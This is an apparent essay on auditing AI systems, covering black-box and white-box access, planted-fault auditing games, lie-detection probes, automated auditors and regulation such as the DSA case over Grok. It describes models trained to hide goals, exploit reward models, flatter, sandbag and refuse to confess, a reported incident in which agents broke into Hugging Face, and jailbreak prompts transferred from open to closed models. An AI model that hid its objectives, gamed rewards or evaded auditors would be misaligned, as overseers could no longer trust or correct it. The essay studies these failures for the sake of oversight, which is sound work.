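*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, September 2026) shows how seeds and fingerprints work in practice. Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps, each handled by an AI agent. A program introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and each agent filed a report. Another model then read the reports and tried to identify where the fault had entered.

Arslan registered a public plan before collecting the main data, froze the prompt text and recorded its digest. A program generated the 480 basic cases from a recorded seed, with 96 faults at each of the five steps. The program's own digest is stored with the plan, so a reader can check that the program is the original, run it with the seed and get the same cases without downloading them.

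In the plan, Arslan predicted that agents would become worse at raising the alarm in longer chains if they shared responsibility. Data from 345,600 requests to each of two models didn't support this, and Arslan reports the failed prediction first. The most interesting result came from a later, exploratory test, in which Arslan deleted the line in each report that named the suspected source of the fault. For one of the two models, this raised the reviewing model's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when no agent had named the true source, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when an agent had. Because the plan is public, readers can see that Arslan hadn't predicted this result.

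It also exposes departures from the plan. The reviewing model was supposed to see only the messages between agents, but the system had no such messages, so Arslan used the reports instead. Arslan acknowledges this may have contributed to one of the main comparisons. Another planned analysis needed two human raters and never took place.

The release initially left out the models' raw replies, which take up 5.6 gigabytes and which Arslan planned to archive only on publication. Readers could recompute every figure from the data derived from those replies, but they couldn't yet check whether the software had read the replies correctly.

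Arslan also considered that a company could misuse the findings to hide its responsibility for a fault, but decided to publish because operators can inspect and correct the weakness.

A frozen prompt can still contain a mistake. In one run, the reviewing model's instructions stated that someone had introduced a fault, even for cases that had none. The model accepted this false premise in 62.3% of the faultless cases for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other, although no agent had raised an alarm. With neutral instructions, it made no accusations in 7,996 such cases. A matching digest would have shown only that the instructions hadn't changed, so somebody had to read them to find the mistake.

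## What can an auditor who sees only outputs miss?

Suppose the medicines chatbot gives patients good advice but steers anyone who mentions being a pharmacist towards one company's painkillers. All 200 of the auditor's prompts are written as if by patients, so the bias wouldn't affect the failure rate she measures. Sending 10,000 more questions from patients wouldn't reveal it either. If she could read the model's training data or study its internals, she might find the bias, provided she knew what to look for.

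### The argument for inside access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that thorough audits need both white-box and "outside-the-box" access. They use the second term for information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

A basic objection to black-box audits is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they mostly find the failures they think to look for. Even 300 tests without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like the ones tested. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model why it gave an answer is little help, because its explanation often doesn't match how it arrived at the answer.

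An auditor with access to a model's weights can search for failures automatically. She calculates how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, and keeps the changes that make a harmful reply more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. But auditors without the weights can use prompts found this way on another model. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who ran the search on an open-weight model and then sent the prompts to the closed ones.

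An auditor with more access can also train the model further. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, which may hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. Several teams have almost entirely undone a model's safeguards by training it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who tries this learns what the model might do for someone who stole it.

Studying a model's activations could, in principle, show that it won't behave in a certain way. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit users' politics. With prompts alone, she can show at most that it didn't in the cases she tried. She would have stronger evidence if no software could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the chatbot's answers can't depend on information that is missing from its activations. Casper and colleagues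 acknowledge that the methods for this are imperfect. A capable chatbot's activations also probably contain what users say about themselves, so few chatbots would pass this test.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. They also see advantages in it, because the results show how the system would behave in practice. An odd pattern in the activations may never affect anything a user reads. They leave open when an auditor needs more access. One way to find out is to plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it.

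### Auditors against planted faults

In a 2025 auditing game, four teams of people tried to find a language model's hidden objective. The model's developers had trained it to exploit the quirks of reward models, which score replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access.

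This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to the API, so its failure could have been bad luck. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes a public copy of the model, which researchers built from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. In a brief study, simple black-box methods failed to uncover the copy's objective. The researchers did find a relevant feature (a pattern of activations that software links to a concept) inside the model. It was related to reinforcement learning and was active when the model exploited the reward model's quirks. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick that feature out from many others.

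People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Other researchers therefore had AI agents audit the original model in place of the human teams, and Sheshadri and colleagues later extended this to many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

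The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model at a time and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is generous, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe. The team tested 13 configurations, consisting of ordinary chat alone and chat with each of 12 extra tools, and ran each one 16 times per model. The table shows six of them:

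| What the agent could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Read the results of a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
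| Alter the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best configurations seem to have done better because of the number and variety of their prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never tried doing so.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools made the agent slightly worse than with chat alone. Altering the activations to promote honesty did the most damage, because the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which misled the agent.

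One of the planted behaviours closely resembles the invented pharmacist bias. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as one, compared the replies with those given to researchers from other companies, and found the favouritism. With the milder secrecy training, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

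White-box tools helped more with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it could see a list of the model's active features, several of which concerned regulation. It found the scepticism in 15 runs when it could have the model continue plain text.

### Why the game and AuditBench disagree

The successful teams in the 2025 game could read the training data, but none of the agent's 13 configurations in AuditBench included it, so AuditBench didn't test whether the data helps. If access to the data explains the teams' success, the two results don't conflict.

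"Black-box" access in AuditBench also includes more than most outsiders get. The three best techniques require control over the raw text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the replies. Consumer apps generally don't allow this, and a company's developer interface may not either. An outsider who can only chat is closer to the agent with the 35.5% success rate. The increase to 58% therefore came partly from better access, though not to the model's internals.

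These techniques seem to work by getting a model to reproduce material like its training data. They worked best on models trained on documents, where an auditor who had the model continue plain text found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents how hard future frontier models will be to audit. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

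The agent was also a weak investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. Its feature list pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert, or a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, might well have asked the right question.

So AuditBench is better evidence that auditors struggle to use white-box tools than that the tools are useless. An auditor choosing between the weights and a good prompt generator should probably take the prompt generator, unless she has colleagues who know how to read the weights. But a prompt generator may not be enough to find some faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

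### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps with three audit tasks. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks each trained for one task, rather than people or agents. They varied how far into the model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was, as a measure of computing power.

In one task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs. The failure rate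 that the medicines auditor measures is also an average over outputs, so she would probably gain more from extra prompts than from seeing the weights.

The results were very different in the second task, where the developer could cheat by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to another input, chosen to reverse the prediction while still looking plausible. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Probes with access to every layer averaged about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

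A company also can't easily fake answers for an outside auditor who looks like an ordinary customer, as long as the model doesn't recognise the prompts as a test. A contracted evaluator who works through a dedicated account lacks that protection, so inside access matters more to her.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the models' internals. They scored 0.92 with 100 examples and access to the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to that layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing.

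Those scores apply only to the kind of lie that the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intent. Training on more examples often made this drop worse, perhaps because the probes learned to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lying. An auditor who wants a lie detector therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of lie she wants to detect, and she may not have any for a company's private model.

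Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company reluctant to share its model's internals could sometimes offer free queries or computing power instead. This seems reasonable for measuring averages, but it wouldn't have worked for the faked answers, where no number of queries made up for seeing only the predictions. The classifiers in the first two tasks had just five inputs each, so the figures for large models could be quite different.

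### When the auditor is a model

Some auditors now use a model to run the whole conversation. Petri, an open-source tool, works much like SimpleAudit, with an auditing model that plays the user and a judge that scores the target. The auditing model also invents the scenario and the target's surroundings. This produces varied prompts with little manual work, but the score then depends partly on how well the auditing model provokes the behaviour.

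In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found that what an auditor misses can depend heavily on what the auditing model has read. They used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They tried four pairings of an auditing model and a target, with 20 runs for almost every combination of pairing and condition. A panel of three models scored each run from 1 to 10.

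Other researchers had recommended giving the auditing model some real software to draw on, to make tests more realistic. Doing this reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored near the minimum, so their scores couldn't have fallen much. Giving the auditing model records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

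The records were mostly unnecessary, since the scores rose nearly as much when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract. The abstract probably gave the auditing model ideas for provoking the behaviour. The software's effect is harder to explain. In the two pairings where the scores fell, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The targets may have cheated less in realistic scenarios, or the software may have limited what the auditing model could invent.

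Slater and colleagues found no consistent change in two other behaviours, giving in to a user and following harmful instructions. When they described reward hacking differently, the boost from the records disappeared. But a reader who saw the score of 1.3 and not the 4.8 could easily conclude that the target rarely cheats. Anyone who publishes an automated audit should include everything the auditing model received, and ideally results with and without it.

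Safeguards on the auditing model can also interfere with an audit. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor in the tests of harmful instructions, its provider refused requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had the software. Slater and colleagues had to exclude the pairings with refused requests from their analysis.

### What no prompt can reveal

The medicines auditor can't learn from better prompts whether the company trained the chatbot on her questions, whether its own tests had already found the warfarin problem, or how many people ask about mixing medicines. A model may recite a passage it has memorised, but a passage it doesn't recite could still have been in its training data.

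Casper and colleagues cite studies that examined widely used public training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Nobody outside the company can do such a study for most leading models, because their training data is not public.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much companies disclose. They scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of spring 2025. The average was 41, but companies did much worse on some subjects that an outside auditor can't investigate:

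| Subject | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% of the points on average; eight companies scored zero |
| How people use the model | 25% of the points on average |
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 companies published results, and two of them the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
| Tests of the model's risks | Four published results at release, and one of them the code and prompts |
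| Overlap between training data and test questions | None |

Even with the code and prompts, readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation unless they know how much of the test was in the training data. Only the developer can compare its whole training set with the test.

The average had been 58 the year before. Some of that drop is due to changes in the index, since the researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions and made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The team had to compile the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

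IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and put the cost of one model in its flagship Granite family at about $10 million, so it probably has less to lose from disclosure than a company in an expensive race for the best consumer chatbot. Wan and colleagues also point to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to withhold information about training data. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by openly describing poor practices.

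Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on environmental costs had fallen sharply since late 2023. One developer they interviewed called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing. Another said bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Outsiders can test a model to make up for some of the missing information about bias, but testing can't supply the missing information about energy. Developers themselves may lack some of the facts. One said that certain computing providers won't reveal the zip code of their data centre, and the location affects how much power the work consumes.

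### Three researchers, six days

Companies worry that auditors with inside access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. A company could build an interface that lets auditors analyse a model's internals without copying the weights, though designing one that is both flexible and secure remains difficult. It could also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors' contracts could include confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

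An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how such access can limit an auditor's independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave access to three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues add that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

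The researchers could study how the agents had reasoned and worked together, which no outsider could have seen, but they couldn't prompt the main model to test whether it would do the same thing again. An ordinary auditor can repeat her questions as often as she likes, but she never sees the company's records.

METR states at the start of its report that, apart from the redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That's a useful safeguard, because if OpenAI had cut a finding that mattered, the researchers would have had to withhold the statement or lie. Readers still can't check whether they would agree with METR about what was important, or know what a question beyond the seven asked would have uncovered.

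METR called the investigation brief and wants later ones to go much further. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators looking for the causes of such an incident should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. For now, an outsider needs the company's agreement to do any of this with a private model. METR considers narrower inquiries useful too, because they can give the public basic facts sooner.

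## What can governments do with a published audit?

If the medicines auditor sends her files to a drug regulator, the saved reply that told someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen gives the regulator a good reason to write to the company and ask what it knows. That reply isn't enough to justify a fine, and a thousand more replies might not be either.

### Six decisions

Of the actions a government might take in response to an audit, opening an inquiry requires the least evidence. One genuine harmful reply shows that the chatbot can give one, and a rough failure rate helps a small regulator decide which of several chatbots to examine first. The same reply can justify demanding information the auditor couldn't see, such as the company's own test results or the number of users who ask about mixing medicines.

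A regulator has to know what is causing a problem to order a specific fix, and an auditor who sees only outputs can rarely identify the cause. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, such as verifying advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks. A published rate of scam advertisements could have shown that the problem was large, but not which of Meta's procedures to change. A regulator could instead order a result, such as a failure rate below 1%, and leave the method to the company. It would then have to check compliance with new prompts, because a company can train its model to pass a known test.

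A public hospital choosing between two chatbots can use a published audit to compare them, provided that the audit's prompts resemble what the hospital's patients ask. The hospital does not need to know why the chatbots behave differently to make this choice.

Certifying that a chatbot is safe is much harder, because the certifier has to show that serious failures are rare even in situations nobody tested. An audit that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those it tested.

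The evidence needed to prove liability depends on the law. In an injury case, a court will want proof that someone was hurt and that the chatbot's answer caused it. The auditor's 6% is a share of replies, so it doesn't show how many people took ibuprofen and bled. A deception case requires less evidence. If the company had advertised that its chatbot always warns about dangerous combinations, one saved reply without such a warning would contradict the advertisement.

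| Decision | Evidence it needs | What a published audit can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Existence proof; a rough rate helps | Both |
| Demand information | Existence proof | This, and a list of what outsiders can't see |
| Order a fix | Cause; rates before and after | The rates, but seldom the cause |
| Choose a supplier | Comparison on the buyer's own kind of task | This, if the prompts match the task |
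| Certify safety | Absence of serious failures in all relevant conditions | An upper bound for the kind of prompt tested |
| Prove liability | Breach of a duty; often harm and its cause | Examples of the behaviour; sometimes proof that a claim was false |

### The European Commission and Grok

The EU's investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images looks at first like a triumph for outside auditors:

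| Date | Outside auditors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | | Sends X questions about Grok |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its first audit | Calls the images unlawful and appalling |
| 8 January | | Orders X to keep all its documents on Grok until the end of the year |
| 20 January | AI Forensics reports fewer such images on X but explicit ones on Grok's own app and website | |
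| 22 January | CCDH publishes its estimate of three million images | |
| 26 January | | Opens a formal investigation |

The order of events is weak evidence that the audits had any influence, though. The September questions, which PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* mentions, came before any of these audits, and the Commission had been investigating X on other grounds since 2023. The January order extended an earlier one, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. Anyone with an X account could see the images, and officials in many countries were condemning them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the official summary of the new case, doesn't name any outside audit.

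Marc Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero in *We can have retaliation against us* that his group was working on its Grok findings with regulators, including those in Australia, Britain and California. The audits may well have given the Commission useful numbers or made it act sooner, but no public document shows that they did.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and to send the Commission a special report before adding a feature that greatly changes those risks. Counting images can show that the danger was real, and the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", but a count can't answer the legal question because it doesn't show what X did before launching the feature. *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reports that a senior official said there were grounds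 to believe X had made no special assessment of Grok.

Some of the evidence about X's procedures is public. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. X may dispute that. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026.

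Outsiders' influence is much better documented in an earlier case. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping a poor public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence, which included X's answers to official questions, independent studies, interviews with experts and the Commission's own tests.

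One study by a French research institute found that only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users appeared in X's archive. The Commission confirmed the problem with its own research. It also tested the archive's search tool and found that every request took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even when there were no results, because the tool always waited for 100 checks of two seconds each.

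This seems a sensible way to use an outside audit, because the Commission cited the institute's work but didn't have to take its word for it. Fabbri points out that researchers without confidential information could, in principle, have reached most of the same results, but doubts that such methods will be enough for harder cases, such as proving that a feed is addictive. Proving what X knew about Grok is probably another of the harder cases.

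In May 2026 the Commission published its decision to fine X, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). In July it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X has asked an EU court to annul the fine. The US government backed that challenge in September, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* (2026).

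### What Oregon and Virginia have to prove

The US states of Oregon and Virginia have sued SpaceX, which now owns X and Grok, over what Grok's makers said (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia alleges only deception, while Oregon also alleges that some design choices, including the failure to build safeguards, were "unconscionable" under its consumer law.

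*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) lists the statements that Oregon calls misleading or contrasts with its own allegations. They include X's "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, a model card describing Grok's safeguards, and a post in which Musk said he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors made by Grok. Archived images could be strong evidence against some of these statements, but to contradict Musk's claim, the states would have to show what he knew.

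Several of the most striking figures in Oregon's complaint come from records and news reports, not outside tests. The complaint alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in 2025, and that over 90% initially lacked the details needed to act on them, figures an auditor could not have found by prompting Grok.

CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images is less useful here than it sounds, because both lawsuits concern people who hadn't consented and CCDH didn't assess consent. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, nevertheless calls all three million "non-consensual". Vergnolle turns CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images that appeared to show children into "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.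 If a lawyer repeated either version in court, the defence could easily challenge it.

The estimate doesn't determine the penalty either. Oregon can ask for up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia for up to $2,500, but Oregon wants to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable act as a violation, rather than each image.

The company says the users responsible broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Saved conversations could test this, since a user who got an image with a plain one-line request didn't circumvent any safeguards. The states may also be able to demand the company's logs through the court, which would be better evidence than any outside sample.

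### New York's hiring law

New York City requires some employers to publish audit results. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

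The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 20% of men and 17% of women, the ratio for women is 0.85. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The summary must give ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The law sets no passing mark. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has still met this duty, though it may be liable under other laws. The law also requires only aggregate figures, so a job applicant can't recompute them. The figures may not describe the employer's own applicants, because the city's rules let some employers rely on data pooled from several companies.

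In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

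The city hasn't done much to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls didn't reach the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

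Local Law 144 produced a few published ratios and little else that a regulator could act on. I think the main fault was letting employers decide whether the law applied to them, because a missing report then didn't show whether an employer had broken the law. A stricter formula for the ratio wouldn't have helped.

### What newer laws ask for

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and to publish the report. In 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that face the act's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

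The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They may have to publish a summary of their safety report, but not the prompts and replies.

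California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less evaluation. Large developers of frontier models must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an outside test that contradicts a company's report could matter in court. But the law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so harm from a chatbot that gives bad advice about warfarin to one patient at a time wouldn't count.

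Congress could go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None was law on 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

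### Formal audits and assurance levels

Evaluators inside a company could answer questions that outsiders can't. Brundage and colleagues want formal audits to cover the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor has verified:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
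|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considerable reliance on what the company says; mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice; their baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company, a wider view of its risks | Their near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted; more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
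| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audit levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would be useful even if nobody ever reached the fourth, because "independently audited" could currently mean almost anything. But a government that wants a certificate of safety can't get one that rules out deception. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, which would help when a chatbot changes in the months after an audit.

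Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a smaller and more practical kind of assessment. An assessor interviews everyone from a system's leaders to its users, then rates the results and the process that produced them. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They think the assessments found real problems, but they didn't test whether a better process leads to better results.

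Kim and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on output tests alone. They cite earlier research that found AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors focus on what a model does and overlook the organisation behind it. This fits the Grok case, where the main legal issue is X's risk assessment.

Companies usually pay formal auditors and can influence their work, so Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who needs access must still keep to terms agreed with the company, as METR did at OpenAI.

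Outsiders who need no permission can test whatever they like. Faddoul says that regulators often lack the expertise for this work, and that institutions aren't good at "adversarial" methods, such as collecting data that a platform would prefer to withhold. Several outside teams can also study the same product and check one another's work, as happened with Grok. I would rely on formal audits for certification, despite their limits, but a government would do better to protect and fund outsiders if it wants to find problems that nobody thought to put in the audit contract.

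### Permission and retaliation

Outside auditors need more protection than they have. A company can sue them or close their accounts. Even GAO, a government agency, lost accounts while testing dangerous requests.

The fine against X helped some researchers in Europe. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that, as of May 2024, X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' applications for public data under the DSA. X had three part-time employees assessing the applications, and its terms banned collecting the data by other means.

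The Commission decided that X can't ban qualified researchers from scraping public data. They don't need to belong to an institution, live in the EU or ask X first. X can still detect and block them, and the researchers must then show that they qualify. The Delft team thought its ten accounts had probably broken X's rules. It would now have a good argument that those rules couldn't bind it, unless X wins its appeal.

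This helps people who study Grok's public replies, but probably not an auditor who sends prompts to ChatGPT, because those replies aren't public data. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Others have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support one if auditors follow established good practice and victims of real harm still have someone to sue. The EU's voluntary code contains a limited version, in which developers promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they give access to.

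A safe harbour from companies doesn't protect auditors from governments. The DSA entitles a company to see the file against it, so X received the names of people who had supplied evidence. Faddoul says the file then leaked in the United States with AI Forensics' name unredacted, while Musk was attacking X's fine as censorship, and blames the Justice Department. The version of the decision that became public in January 2026 came from the House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican leaders said they had obtained it by subpoena.

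The House Judiciary Committee has demanded that ten technology companies hand over their communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to its report *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). The US government had already announced visa bans in December 2025 on a former EU commissioner and four people who work on online hate and disinformation, including CCDH's chief executive. An auditor who hopes to help a European regulator now has to consider that she could be refused entry to the United States.

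Faddoul says the Commission gives his group no legal help, and he wants a safe harbour and official support for auditors who come under attack. He doesn't ask for more information about the cases because he thinks it's safer not to.

### Who pays, and who runs the model

Regulators pay AI Forensics for some of its work. Faddoul says that much of the EU's research money comes through three-year projects for groups of ten or more organisations, and that nobody can predict three years ahead which chatbot will cause a scandal. Bouchaud discloses that AI Forensics' first Grok report was supported by core grants from three foundations, Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight. Such grants let a team set aside other work to count images over Christmas. Disclosing them is wise because critics can use a group's funding to attack its work.

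Auditors outside rich countries often lack control of the computers, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. Researchers who could decide what to test but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. Free credits for using a model count as only partial control, because the company that gives them can take them back.

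Kenya's AI safety institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Its staff wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and worked on the analysis. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and no public record shows that Kenya ran a model. Adan and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have run the tests itself.

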